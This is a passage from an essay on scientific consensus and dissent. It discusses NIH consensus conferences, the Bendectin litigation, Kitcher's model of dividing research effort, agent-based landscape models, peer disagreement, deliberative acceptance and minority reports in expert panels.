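Solomon is also suspicious of panels meant to produce agreement. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began holding consensus conferences on disputed medical questions in 1977. The panelists, who worked something like a jury, were respected experts with no financial or career interest in the topic. According to an NIH description, they heard researchers and audience members during a two-day public session, then deliberated in private until the morning of the third day.

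Her main objection is about timing. As Miller summarizes it, a consensus statement is premature if the evidence is insufficient and redundant if the evidence is clear. A conference is useful only in between, when the evidence can answer the question but the answer is not yet obvious, and NIH usually missed that period. NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program* gives some support to this criticism, stating that a conference takes place when the evidence is strong but has not yet changed widespread clinical practice. An agency that picks topics this way will often pick questions that researchers have already answered. One of Solomon's examples is the 1994 conference on *Helicobacter pylori*, the ulcer bacterium that Marshall swallowed. It met after the important trials, when researchers and many prominent clinicians already agreed on treating ulcers with antibiotics.

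Solomon also doubts that deliberation improved the panels' conclusions. The NIH tried to guard against commercial and governmental pressure and panelists' attachment to their own research, but not against the effects of speaking order, a forceful chair or lack of sleep. She would rather combine independently formed judgments or analyze the studies statistically.

The philosophers Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel defend the conferences. Their paper *Explicating different ways of consensus making* (2014) distinguishes academic consensus, which researchers reach among themselves, from interface consensus, which forms where science meets society and may involve patients, officials and other laypeople. Agreement among researchers may leave the public's questions unanswered. A 1977 NIH conference and a 1983 Danish one reached different conclusions about breast cancer screening, and the Danish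 panel did not recommend general mammography even for women over 50. New research in the six years between them may explain part of the difference, but countries also differ in how much weight they give to costs.

Kosolosky and Van Bouwel then recheck two of Solomon's examples. The 1994 panel did endorse antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, as expected. But it also considered infected people without ulcers, found too little evidence to justify treating them routinely, and called for new studies. Solomon also said that a 2002 conference on hepatitis C repeated recommendations from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. The FDA had approved one drug, ribavirin, whereas the NIH panel asked which therapy worked best and which patients should receive it.

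This is a good defense of the conferences' usefulness, but it also partly supports Solomon's argument. A panel that turns settled research into advice and lists what remains unknown adds little evidence that the settled claim is true. A layperson should not count the 1994 statement as a second confirmation that bacteria cause ulcers.

Solomon's preferred alternative also has a weakness, since combining separate judgments does not cancel the errors that people share. Wylie, whom Kosolosky and Van Bouwel quote, cites a study in which two thirds of professors chose to hire a candidate named Mark Miller, but fewer than half chose Karen Miller, whose résumé was identical. In a discussion, somebody might notice such a bias.

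Solomon later became more sympathetic. PSA 2022's *Commentary from Miriam Solomon* notes that in her 2015 book she appreciates the importance of consensus conferences in medicine. In Miller's summary, though, she still thinks they help spread and legitimize findings but don't speed up discovery. NIH has since retired the program. A review published by the National Academies had advised it to include well-reasoned minority opinions in its statements, and to say when there were none. That would have let readers see whether a panel had split, even if its timing was poor.

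### Stegenga's three criteria

Nobody has measured whether NIH panels were more accurate than other methods, and Stegenga (2014), in *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, thinks such a test is usually impossible. A panel's job is to combine all the evidence, so any independent check on its answer would just be more evidence for it to combine. He therefore proposes to judge the procedure by three criteria:

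- **Inclusivity:** The panel considers all the available evidence, and not only the kind that its members rate most highly.
- **Evidential Complexity:** It assesses that evidence in several respects, such as quality and relevance. Averaging the results of a contaminated cell study and a trial on the wrong age group would mean little.
- **Constraint:** It narrows the range of opinion about the hypothesis to at least some degree.

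Stegenga applies these criteria to a two-day conference that the Public Health Agency of Canada held in 2006 on whether influenza spreads by touch or through the air over long distances. Many infectious-disease physicians favored touch, citing clinical experience. Occupational health experts and some virologists took the airborne route more seriously, citing animal experiments, mathematical models and outbreaks on airplanes. The participants examined all of this evidence and criticized it in detail, but they did not settle the question. Similar conferences in the United States, in Britain and at the World Health Organization did not settle it either. He concludes that the Canadian conference satisfied Inclusivity and Evidential Complexity but not Constraint.

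This was not obviously a failure. If the evidence was split, an honest panel should have stayed split too. A panel can always appear to achieve Constraint, as geneticists did in the 1950s when they announced fundamental agreement on radiation hazards although their estimates differed more than a thousandfold. Stegenga may also be too pessimistic about measuring accuracy. Later evidence is sometimes much better than what a panel had, and researchers could now compare the 1994 ulcer statement with decades of further work.

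### Bendectin

A court has to reach a verdict even when the experts disagree. In the 1980s and early 1990s, many families sued Merrell in US courts, alleging that its morning sickness drug, Bendectin, had caused birth defects. Miller argues in *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts* that judges gave a consensus more weight than it deserved.

In the early 1980s, trial courts tended to side with the families. From the mid-1980s, a consensus emerged that epidemiology, the study of disease in human populations, was the best way to detect such harm, and that it showed no link between Bendectin and birth defects. Judges cited this consensus as one reason for rejecting the families' claims. They increasingly dismissed cases without a full trial, and appeal courts tended to reverse earlier jury verdicts against Merrell. In *Daubert* (1993), one of the Bendectin cases, the Supreme Court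 told judges to admit only reliable scientific evidence, and listed general acceptance among scientists as one of four indicators of reliability.

Experts on both sides drew on chemical comparisons with other drugs, experiments on cells and tissues, animal studies and human studies. Most human studies from 1981 to 1994 found no effect, and a few were inconclusive. Of nine animal studies from 1981 to 1988, four found harm, three found none and two were inconclusive. In 1985 a group of toxicologists wrote to the journal *Teratology* that they doubted anyone had established the drug's safety. More animal research might have helped, but such research practically stopped. Joseph Sanders, a scholar who defends the courts' reliance on the consensus, links the decline to judges' growing refusal to rely on animal studies or even admit them.

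Miller therefore argues that the consensus was not knowledge-based, because the different kinds of evidence did not appear to agree and, in practice, only epidemiologists shared the consensus. He concludes that judges could not treat the consensus as a further reason on top of the studies behind it. He does not claim that Bendectin caused birth defects or that the courts reached the wrong verdicts.

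His test may be too strict about mixed evidence. Animal studies often use very high doses and produce many false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that each conclusive study finds harm 90% of the time if a drug is harmful to humans and 40% of the time if it is not, and that the studies err independently. Four positive results and three negative ones are then about eight times as likely for a harmless drug as for a harmful one. A drug that harmed only some species could also produce a split, so the calculation isn't decisive, but it shows that seemingly conflicting results can together favor one side.

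His criticism of the courts is harder to answer. The experts disagreed about whether human studies should outweigh animal studies, and judges helped decide that question by excluding the animal studies. The judges could not then treat the resulting agreement as independent support for their decision.

Miller thinks Solomon would say the animal research ended too soon, because some of it had found harm, but he does not commit himself to that view. Bendectin was already off the market by the time the research stopped, and the money might have done more good elsewhere. Solomon's rule doesn't account for this, because it distributes effort according to a theory's existing successes rather than the value of further research.

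## Dissent and the division of labor among rival hypotheses

Solomon would keep researchers on a rival theory because it already explains something that the favored theory does not. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave reasons to hear even rivals that have no successes yet. A silenced opinion may be true, and people who refuse to hear it because they are sure it is false assume they cannot be mistaken. It may be mostly false but contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. And if the accepted view is entirely true, people who never have to defend it will come to hold it as a prejudice and forget first its grounds and then its meaning.

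Mill meant his defense of dissent to cover science. He made an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side, but thought that in natural science some other explanation of the same facts is always possible. One of his examples was phlogiston, which chemists once believed burning materials gave off. On his view, a student who can't say why chemists gave up phlogiston for oxygen doesn't know the grounds for believing in oxygen. Mill accepted that more and more doctrines would pass out of dispute as knowledge grew, but he wanted teachers to find some substitute for the missing opponents. He also wanted people to hear objections from those who believe them, since a teacher's summary wouldn't do the objections justice.

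These are good reasons to let dissenters speak, which requires few resources, but they don't show that anyone should fund a dissenter's laboratory. The twentieth-century philosopher Paul Feyerabend went further and urged scientists to develop theories incompatible with the accepted one, because some of a theory's failures show up only when it is compared with an alternative.

His best-known example was Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles suspended in water. On the strict nineteenth-century reading of thermodynamics, heat in water at an even temperature could not keep anything moving, so the jiggling contradicted the theory. But no one could have shown this directly, because it would have meant tracking a particle exactly and measuring the minute amount of heat the water lost to it. Physicists recognized the contradiction after Albert Einstein used a rival account, in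 which heat is the motion of molecules, to predict how far the particles should drift, and Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed the prediction. The example shows that a well-developed alternative can help expose a failure in an accepted theory, but it doesn't show which of the countless possible alternatives are worth developing.

The philosophers Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt studied a more recent dispute. In 2003 a team digging on the Indonesian island of Flores found the skeleton of an adult about a meter tall, with a brain roughly a third the size of a modern human's. The discoverers announced a new species, *Homo floresiensis*. Critics thought it was a modern human with a growth disorder. According to Dellsén's summary, De Cruz and De Smedt value such disagreement because it leads scientists to gather more evidence, re-examine their existing evidence and assumptions, and ask whether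 they have seen only what they expected. Researchers later compared the skull with those of people with abnormally small brains, and studied the wrist and foot bones. In 2016 another team described similar small fossils from Flores that were about 700,000 years old, much too old to be modern humans. The critics were probably wrong, but they gave their opponents a reason to run tests they might otherwise have skipped. It is hard to say how much the critics added, because the discoverers would have kept digging anyway.

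### A simulated dispute over phlogiston

One reason to build models is that nobody can rerun history without the dissenters. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates chemists choosing between phlogiston and oxygen. In its simplified version, the phlogiston theory predicts that a burned solid loses mass, and the oxygen theory predicts that it gains mass. Each "pluralist" chemist separately tracks what each theory predicts and how probable each theory is. A "monist" has only one set of estimates and no theories to choose between.

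In the first simulation, 16 pluralists saw solids lose mass for 80 rounds and then gain it. They came to favor phlogiston, stayed with it for a while after the evidence changed, then became uncertain and later switched to oxygen.

In the second simulation, solids gained mass throughout, but eight chemists observed only mass and the other eight observed only gas uptake. When the chemists shared only what each theory predicted, the mass observers favored the oxygen theory and the gas observers favored the phlogiston theory. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favored oxygen. The gas observers' preference for phlogiston may be an artifact of the setup, since both theories start with the same average prediction for gas uptake but the phlogiston theory's prediction is slightly more precise.

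In the third, four chemists saw all the evidence and twenty received only faint evidence about gas and mass. The twenty became nearly certain of the oxygen theory within the 600 rounds only if the chemists shared their support for the theories. When the chemists shared only their predictions, the twenty switched more slowly than with no communication. This is probably because the four had adjusted the phlogiston theory's predictions to fit the new measurements, and sharing the adjusted predictions made the theory look less bad to everyone else.

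This fits Feyerabend's idea that comparison can reveal a theory's failure. But a monist's inability to notice a change of theory follows almost by definition, because a monist has no theories. The simulations also don't test his practical advice, as Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge. Both theories stay available throughout, and the simulated chemists neither invent theories nor choose experiments. A test of the advice would compare a community that discarded oxygen while phlogiston was ahead with one that kept a few people working on oxygen.

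### Ten workers and two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, starts from the same episode in chemistry. Nearly every European chemist favored phlogiston in 1774, and by 1804 the theory was dead. Kitcher imagines that one experiment, at noon on April 23, 1787, moved the balance of evidence from 51–49 for phlogiston to 51–49 against it. If every chemist had followed the evidence perfectly, they would all have changed sides as soon as they heard the news. Anyone in charge of chemistry would have preferred some to switch more slowly, so that chemists kept working on both theories while the evidence was so close.

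A simpler example than his shows how a group's chance of success depends on how it divides its workers between methods. Ten workers want to find the structure of a molecule and have two methods, exactly one of which can work. There is a 0.7 probability that method A is the viable one and a 0.3 probability that method B is. If *n* workers use the viable method, they succeed with probability 1 − (1/2)*ⁿ*, so one worker has a 50% chance and two have a 75% chance.

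| Workers on A | Workers on B | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 69.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 84.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 92.2% |
| 7 | 3 | 95.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 96.9% |

The tenth worker on A adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, because nine people will almost certainly succeed if A works at all. The same person would add 15 points as the first worker on B. Kitcher derives a general formula for cases like this one, in which each extra worker adds less than the one before. If *N* workers are available, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two methods' chances of being viable, and a method with *n* workers succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), the best number to put on the first method is

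*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Here *k* measures how quickly a method responds to effort. In the example it is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the formula gives 5.6 workers, which rounds to six. Small groups have less reason to divide. Two workers should both use A, but a group of three should send one to B.

Now suppose each worker picks the method more likely to be viable. All ten choose A, and the group fails about 30% of the time. Knowing what the others are doing doesn't change this if each worker only wants to be on the method that finds the answer, because a worker who stays with A has a 70% chance of that, while one who leaves for B alone has a 15% chance.

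Ambitious scientists can do better. Suppose the discovery carries a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. With all ten scientists on A, each has about a 7% chance of the prize. The first to move to B has a 15% chance. A second also gains by moving, and so does a third, whose chance rises from 8.72% to 8.75%. A fourth would drop from 9.9% to 7.0%, and so stays on A. Although no one is trying to help the group, it settles with seven on A and three on B and succeeds about 96% of the time.

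Science's priority rule offers roughly this kind of prize. The first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and a close second gets little or nothing. Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this apparently harsh rule makes sense because it spreads effort across research programs in a way that benefits society. The rule suits problems like the molecule, where finding the answer a second time is worth little.

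Kitcher also shows that ambition can fail to spread scientists across methods when a method needs a critical mass of people before it has much chance. Suppose there are a hundred workers, and A and B are as likely to be viable as before, but the first few workers add little to a method's chance of success, and it reaches its full potential at 25. On Kitcher's curve for such cases, a lone worker on B has about a 0.14% chance of the prize, against 0.7% for staying on A, so nobody switches. If the head of a ten-person laboratory moves everyone to B, each member's chance rises to about 1.1%. Kitcher concludes that some local autocracy can make a field more flexible.

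The model assumes that everyone recognizes a correct answer immediately. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that many published findings don't hold up and that the priority rule discourages anyone from repeating the work. In the example, a false announcement by those working on A could end research on B, and no one would earn a prize for exposing it. The prize may also go to the wrong person. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that credit depends on how news of a discovery travels through a community, which can put some scientists at a disadvantage. A researcher who expects to lose the credit has less reason to try the neglected method.

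### Followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, modeled scientists who have to discover which approaches are promising, unlike Kitcher's workers, who know the odds before they choose. Their "landscape" is a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square represents a way of investigating a topic, with its own questions, instruments and background theories, and its height represents how important that approach's findings would be. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. "Controls" climb by trial and error and ignore everyone else. "Followers" prefer squares that others have already visited, and "mavericks" avoid them.

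Mavericks did far better than the others. Weisberg and Muldoon reported that adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of important squares explored from 17% to 28%. They inferred that mavericks stimulate followers to do better work. Since original research probably costs more than imitation, they recommended many followers and a few mavericks.

Much of this came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the code and found that two of the three rules didn't work as described. Controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. Followers were supposed to move to a visited square if it was higher than their own, but the code had them move if it was *at least as high*. A lone follower on flat ground therefore stepped back to the square it had just left, then forward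 again, indefinitely. The table gives the results for groups of ten before and after the repairs, with average times for the runs that found both summits.

| Rule | Weisberg and Muldoon: runs finding both summits | Average steps | Alexander and colleagues: runs finding both summits | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

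The two teams apparently placed their scientists differently at the start, which may be why the mavericks did worse the second time. Alexander and colleagues then counted the followers' and mavericks' discoveries separately. A hundred working followers explored 23% of the important squares on their own and 21% when 50 mavericks were present. The mavericks added their own discoveries but didn't stimulate the followers to make more.

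The corrections to the landscape model do not affect Kitcher's argument, because the two concern different kinds of division of labor. Kitcher's argument is about scientists working on different projects, and his ten prize-seekers end up on different methods even though they all choose in the same way. The landscape model was supposed to show that a field also needs a mixture of temperaments, with scientists using different rules to choose their projects, but the corrected model does not show this.

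Later models still support part of the idea. Thoma (2014) argues in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* that Weisberg and Muldoon made implausible modeling choices, and offers a different landscape in which explorers and imitators do benefit from each other. The benefit disappears if scientists are too inflexible in changing topics or know too little about work unlike their own. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, finds that a mixture of styles helps only on sufficiently difficult problems. Alexander and colleagues doubt that this kind of model can settle the matter, since the results depend on the shape of the landscape and nobody knows the shape of a real one. On very rugged landscapes, where a small change of approach can have an effect of any size, copying a colleague's improvement gave their simulated scientists no advantage. This dependence on the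 landscape seems a fair reason to put more weight on Kitcher's simple arithmetic, which needs fewer guesses about what research is like.

### How a dissenter can be reasonable

A field may need someone to work on method B, but that gives nobody a reason to *believe* in B. When two people with the same evidence and ability reach opposite conclusions, one of them has made a mistake, and neither has any special reason to think it was the other. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement. Dellsén notes that disagreement with a whole community of such peers should count for even more.

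Suppose ten experts judge a yes-or-no question independently, each is right 80% of the time, and there is no reason beforehand to favor either answer. One expert says no. If one colleague says yes, the dissenter should put the chance that no is correct at 50%. If two colleagues say yes, the chance falls to 20%, and if all nine do, it is about 1 in 65,000.

Real dissenters seldom face odds like that, because their colleagues' judgments are rarely independent. Like the guru's followers, nine colleagues who had copied one review article would count as a single opponent, and the odds would be even again. A dissenter may also have evidence that the others lack. Alexander du Toit, who defended continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, knew the geology of southern Africa firsthand. But this excuse weakens once the dissenter has published the evidence and competent colleagues remain unconvinced after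 studying it. Most people who hold an unpopular view can also persuade themselves that the majority hasn't thought about it properly.

Another answer is to separate working on a theory from believing it. In the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of acceptance, introduced earlier, a scientist can accept a theory without believing it. Will Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* (2018) describes a stronger commitment, endorsement, for researchers who champion a theory. They defend the theory and build on it, and may do so partly because the field benefits from having an advocate for it. The worker on B can then say, without contradiction, "B has a 30% chance, and I'm going to work on it."

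Kitcher considered this kind of answer in 1990 and thought it incomplete. A scientist who only wants to hold true beliefs seems to have no reason to develop a theory that is probably false, since that will tend to produce more falsehoods. Developing it makes sense if the scientist also cares whether the community finds the truth, or wants the prize. The answer therefore depends on scientists having one of these other motives, and presumably plenty do.

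The greater difficulty for outsiders is interpreting such a dissenter's advocacy. If researchers defend theories because the field needs advocates, counting the advocates on each side doesn't show what they think is true. A survey would have to ask researchers how probable they consider each theory, as well as which one they work on. It is also unclear whether people argue as well for a view they don't hold as for one they do. Mill doubted it, and psychologists have since compared real and assigned dissenters in the laboratory.

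Dellsén's case for expert autonomy gives dissenters a reason to speak up even if they don't want to spend years on an unpopular theory. When experts defer to one another, their majority view can become less reliable for the public. In the earlier example, eleven independent experts who were each right 60% of the time produced a correct majority about 75% of the time. If only three judge for themselves and the other eight adopt the majority view of those three, each of the eight is right about 65% of the time instead of 60%, so deferring is sensible for them. But the majority of the eleven is also right only about 65% of the time, which makes it ten percentage points less reliable for a layperson who trusts it.

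This is a convincing argument for *reporting* an independent judgment, but it doesn't require anyone to believe that judgment after hearing the others. An expert could say, "My own reading of the evidence is no, but since nearly everyone disagrees with me, I think the answer is probably yes." A panel that collected both statements would let the public count independent readings without asking its members to be stubborn. The argument also applies only within an expert's own field, since a physicist who refuses to defer to biologists about evolution doesn't improve anyone's evidence.

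### When good reasoning makes a bad group

In 2011, Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks generalized the conflict between individuals and groups in their independence thesis, which holds that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. They set out four criteria of rationality and proved that the thesis holds under them. Advice on how a scientist should reason therefore doesn't settle how a scientific community should be organized.

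The ten workers illustrate both halves, if a rational worker is one who backs the method more likely to work. Ten such workers all choose A and succeed 70% of the time. If a crank who is certain that B will work replaces one of them, the group succeeds 85% of the time. Someone could remove the conflict between individual and group rationality by defining a rational worker as one who does whatever is best for the group. Kitcher thinks that only hides the problem, because this altruistic ideal is quite different from what philosophers have usually meant by rationality.

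In *Better than Best*, Wu (2023) found the same conflict in a model without cranks. The model's landscape has many separate peaks and over a million possible solutions to a problem, each a string of twenty zeros and ones. Agents mostly try changing one digit at a time, and every few rounds they look at their neighbors' solutions. In one community, everyone copies the best solution they can see, while in the other, everyone picks at random from the solutions better than their own. The second community improves more slowly but usually ends up with a better answer.

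Suppose five solutions rank from A, the worst, to E, the best. The agents start with the three lowest, D is within reach of B, and E is within reach of C. Agents who copy the best solution all gather at C and find E. But if the ranking of the starting points had been misleading, with the best solution within reach of B, they would have left B before anyone explored around it. Agents who copy any better solution, not just the best, spread over B and C and search around both if they have enough time between rounds of copying. Wu's result held in every setting where agents copied less often than every round, but was less reliable when they copied constantly.

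Wu's agents have an easier task than a dissenter who is defending a theory that looks worse than its rival. They never move to a solution worse than their own, and only pass up a chance to move to the best one at once. Even so, the sacrifice is real. In a mixed community, those who copied the best did better early on and later shared the benefits of the others' exploration. Wu suggests paying for exploratory work, or making room for people who enjoy trying out odd ideas, since the quality of their solutions alone gives agents no reason to hold back. (The models of how long such variety must last before a network of researchers agrees raise the further question of whether fast communication does harm.)

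Kitcher's prize leaves a similar gap. Suppose method A has a 90% chance of being viable and method B only 10%. If all ten workers choose A, the group succeeds 90% of the time, and each worker has about a 9% chance of the prize. A worker alone on B would have a 5% chance, so nobody switches. Yet one stubborn person on B would raise the group's chance of success to 95%, and the best division, seven on A and three on B, would raise it to 98%. In this example, workers who care only about the prize won't try B if its chance of being viable is less than about 17%, although the group would gain from having a worker on B at anything above 0.2%. Between those figures, the field depends on dissenters who are overconfident or public-spirited, or on someone willing to fund them.

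The 0.2% figure assumes that the ten workers have nothing else to do. If each could do as much good on another problem as by raising the chance of success here by two percentage points, B would deserve its first worker only if its chance were above 4%. Kitcher's own calculation for rival theories can be stricter. He compares putting everyone on the likelier theory with giving both theories enough people for a fair trial. Dividing is better if

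*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities of the two theories, *p* is the chance that the true one overcomes its current problems, *u*₁ is the value of having had everyone on the true theory from the start, and *u*₂ is the smaller value of settling the dispute after dividing. With *p* at 0.5 and *u*₂ at four fifths of *u*₁, the weaker theory needs a probability above 30%. In 1787, on Kitcher's imagined figures, phlogiston would have passed easily. Joseph Priestley was still defending it in print in 1800, and Kitcher thinks it was no bad thing for chemistry that he and a few others gave the theory every last chance. By then its probability was perhaps too low for any of these calculations to justify the effort, and Priestley, who had isolated oxygen himself, might have done more for chemistry by working on something else.

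## Agreeing on the process while publishing the dissent

Chemists could leave Priestley to defend phlogiston and get on with their own work. The twelve specialists advising the health ministry can't do the same, because the ministry wants one answer about the screening test. Eight think the test saves lives and four don't. Beatty and Moore propose a way to give the ministry an answer without pretending that the four have changed their minds.

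*Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) starts from a dilemma. As Miller summarizes it, critical discussion works well only if some researchers are genuinely committed to a dissenting view, but then the discussion may not end in consensus. A panel that insists on consensus anyway can weaken the discussion by leaving out the committed dissenters, or mislead the public by pressing them to keep quiet.

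Beatty and Moore would instead have the panel openly agree to let a claim stand as the group's view. They build on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account of this kind of agreement, known as joint acceptance. *Explicating different ways of consensus making* gives the example of a faculty board that hires candidate A. A member who preferred candidate B can still acknowledge A as the board's choice.

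Kosolosky and Van Bouwel see two problems with Gilbert's version. Members are supposed to be careful about contradicting the group in public, so outsiders may never hear of the dissent. A group can also jointly accept a claim so weak that almost anyone could sign it. Their example is the biochemist Peter Mitchell, who published a table showing growing agreement with his theory of how cells capture energy. The shared version of the theory was so minimal that some of the theory's strong opponents endorsed it too.

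Beatty and Moore therefore add a condition. A group "deliberatively accepts" a claim if and only if its members have openly agreed to let the claim stand as the group's position because of the quality of their deliberation. The screening panel could then announce both that all twelve members consider the discussion adequate and accept "the test saves lives" as the panel's answer, and that four still think it is wrong.

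### Why a losing minority can add credibility

Beatty and Moore argue that this kind of announcement should inspire confidence because it shows that the claim faced a serious alternative. It also shows that the minority, who have the most reason to complain about the process, vouch for it. They felt the others had heard them as equals, and they let the claim stand despite disagreeing with it.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 70% chance that the panel deliberated fairly, and that an eight-to-four majority is right 85% of the time after a fair deliberation and 60% after an unfair one. The ministry should then put the chance that the panel's answer is right at 77.5%. Members of a majority tend to approve of a process that went their way, say 95% of the time if it was fair and 70% if it wasn't, so their approval raises that chance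 only to 79%. If a losing minority approves of a fair process 80% of the time and an unfair one 20%, its approval raises the chance from 77.5% to about 83%.

That is a real but modest gain. The four votes against the test still count against it, so a ministry that reads "accepted by all twelve" as twelve votes in favor is counting four opponents as supporters. The minority's approval also means little if the panel's rules require it, or if refusing would keep the four from being invited again.

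Kosolosky and Van Bouwel object that the proposal asks too much of minorities, who are often unwilling to give in. They add that sometimes no position convinces even half of the participants. Beatty and Moore considered the first objection themselves and saw no good reason to aim lower. A panel could perhaps aim lower without much loss. If the four refused to endorse the process, the panel could report that too, and the ministry would learn that they also disputed how the panel had worked.

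*Political Authority and Scientific Authority* (Moore and Beatty, 2012) argues that the public can also accept a claim without believing it. When health officials say that a vaccine is safe, they mainly want parents to immunize their children. A parent can do so and still question the officials' methods, much as a citizen can obey a law they disapprove of. If this is right, the ministry can reasonably ask doctors to follow the panel's answer, but it can't expect the answer to end their doubts.

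### Kinds of meta-consensus

People who disagree on an answer can still agree about the question, the relevant reasons or the fairness of the process. This is called meta-consensus, and agreement that a discussion was adequate is one form of it. The political theorists Dryzek and Niemeyer distinguish three other forms in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006). In a normative meta-consensus, people recognize one another's values as legitimate but may rank them differently. In an epistemic meta-consensus, they accept the disputed beliefs as credible and relevant. In a preference meta-consensus, they agree on the nature of the choice, such as which options are acceptable or how to compare them.

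Their main example is a disputed road through rainforest in northern Australia. A citizens' jury of twelve considered five options, from sealing the road to closing it. No juror was hostile to the local community's needs or to the environment, so the jury had a normative meta-consensus from the start. At first, no option was the favorite of more than four jurors. By the end, the jury saw the real choice as closing the road or keeping it in any form. The jurors still disagreed about which to do, with seven wanting to close it.

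Agreement about how to compare the options can also prevent a voting paradox. Suppose three experts are deciding whether screening should start at 40, 50 or 60. The first ranks the ages 40, 50, 60, the second ranks them 50, 60, 40, and the third ranks them 60, 40, 50. Two of the three prefer 40 to 50, two prefer 50 to 60, and two prefer 60 to 40. The majority preferences form a cycle, so the result depends on which pair of ages is voted on first. If the experts agree that the only issue is how early to start, the third ranking makes no sense, because someone who likes 60 best should prefer 50 to 40. Without such rankings, the cycle can't occur.

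For a panel judging a factual claim, the epistemic form matters most. Suppose all twelve specialists agree that the question is whether inviting people in their fifties for the test reduces deaths over the next 15 years. They also agree that the relevant evidence is two large trials from the 1980s, which found fewer deaths, and a smaller recent trial, which found no difference. Eight members rely on the older trials because they are larger. The other four think treatment has improved so much that early detection now matters less. Each side considers the other's reading reasonable. The panel has no consensus on the answer, but it can tell the ministry that a longer follow-up of the recent trial would help settle it.

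### Whether process is easier to agree on than substance

Dryzek and Niemeyer expect meta-consensus to be possible more often than ordinary consensus because people have to give up less to reach it. Their best evidence is a dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado, in which 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights, met monthly and then weekly. Neither side changed its values, but they agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities with a range of moral views, and they consented to both moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay people. Afterward, an argument about whether being gay was a choice threatened to escalate, and the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

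The case shows that people can agree on a policy despite a very deep disagreement, though it took them many meetings. It is weaker evidence about scientific disagreements, because the Colorado group could recommend one measure that each side wanted, whereas a scientific panel can't report that a test both does and doesn't save lives.

Scientists also disagree about what counts as good evidence, and when they do, they may find it almost as hard to agree on the relevant reasons as on the answer. Dryzek and Niemeyer themselves say that Kuhn's competing paradigms lack an epistemic meta-consensus, and that the dispute over genetic modification similarly lacks one. In the Bendectin litigation, the experts might have agreed that human and animal studies were both relevant, but they were mostly arguing about how much weight to give each.

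A panel can also be wrong about its own process. Fuerstein (2014), in *Democratic Consensus as an Essential Byproduct*, argues that agreement on procedure has to meet standards that don't depend on anyone's agreement. Twelve people may sincerely believe they considered all the evidence even though they missed an important study. Fuerstein also compares consensus to falling asleep, which people can't do by trying. Scientists who adjust their views in order to agree make their agreement less informative, and the same applies to agreement on process. A ministry would do well to check for itself facts such as whom the panel invited and which studies it discussed.

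### The case for minority reports

Beatty and Moore want outsiders to know that a minority exists. Haixin Dang, in *Minority Reports* (2023), argues that outsiders should also be able to read the minority's reasons. When a scientific group can't reach consensus, Dang proposes that it publish a minority report beside the majority's.

Part of the argument for publishing dissent is that a group determined to speak with one voice tends to say only what everyone can accept. Dang's example is the fourth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its scientists could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea-level rise, so they left that contribution out, and the projected rise was well below what scientists later observed. A majority report avoids some of this dilution, but it can still hide conflicting evidence, how members weigh risks, and that some of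 the majority reached the same conclusion for different reasons.

The US Supreme Court is Dang's model. Its justices publish dissenting opinions, as well as concurring opinions when they support a ruling on other legal grounds. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that nothing does more than an impressive dissent to make a justice refine a majority opinion. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk expects a similar effect on scientific committees, which would take more care not to overstate or understate uncertainty if they knew a dissent might appear.

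Dang does not prescribe an exact form for a minority report, but the argument implies much of its content. The report should give other conclusions one could draw from the same evidence and explain the limits of each view, and its authors should sign it. Groups should use one only when the main text can't deal with the disagreement. newDemocracy's *The Role of Voting* (2019), a guide for citizens' panels, also recommends minority reports when a panel can't agree, and suggests voting methods that let participants say what might change their minds. That information would be useful in a scientific report too.

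The dissenters' reasons matter because the same eight-to-four vote can require different responses. If the four specialists doubt that the screening test prevents deaths, the ministry needs better data. If they think it does prevent deaths but causes too many false alarms and unnecessary operations, more data on deaths won't help, and the ministry has to make a value judgment.

### Cohesion, fringe views and elite capture

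Publishing dissent may break groups up, but Dang argues that hiding it can too, because many journals expect every author to endorse the whole paper, and a scientist who disagrees may have to withdraw. The Many Smiles Collaboration planned for this problem when it brought together 21 laboratories to test whether making a facial expression can produce the matching emotion. It deliberately included both believers and critics, and dissenters could publish their views as a supplement and still receive credit as authors. Nobody needed to, because the main text could cover the disagreements, but the organizers reported that the option had made collaborators more confident about taking part. This is encouraging, but it is only one project, and no serious split tested its rule.

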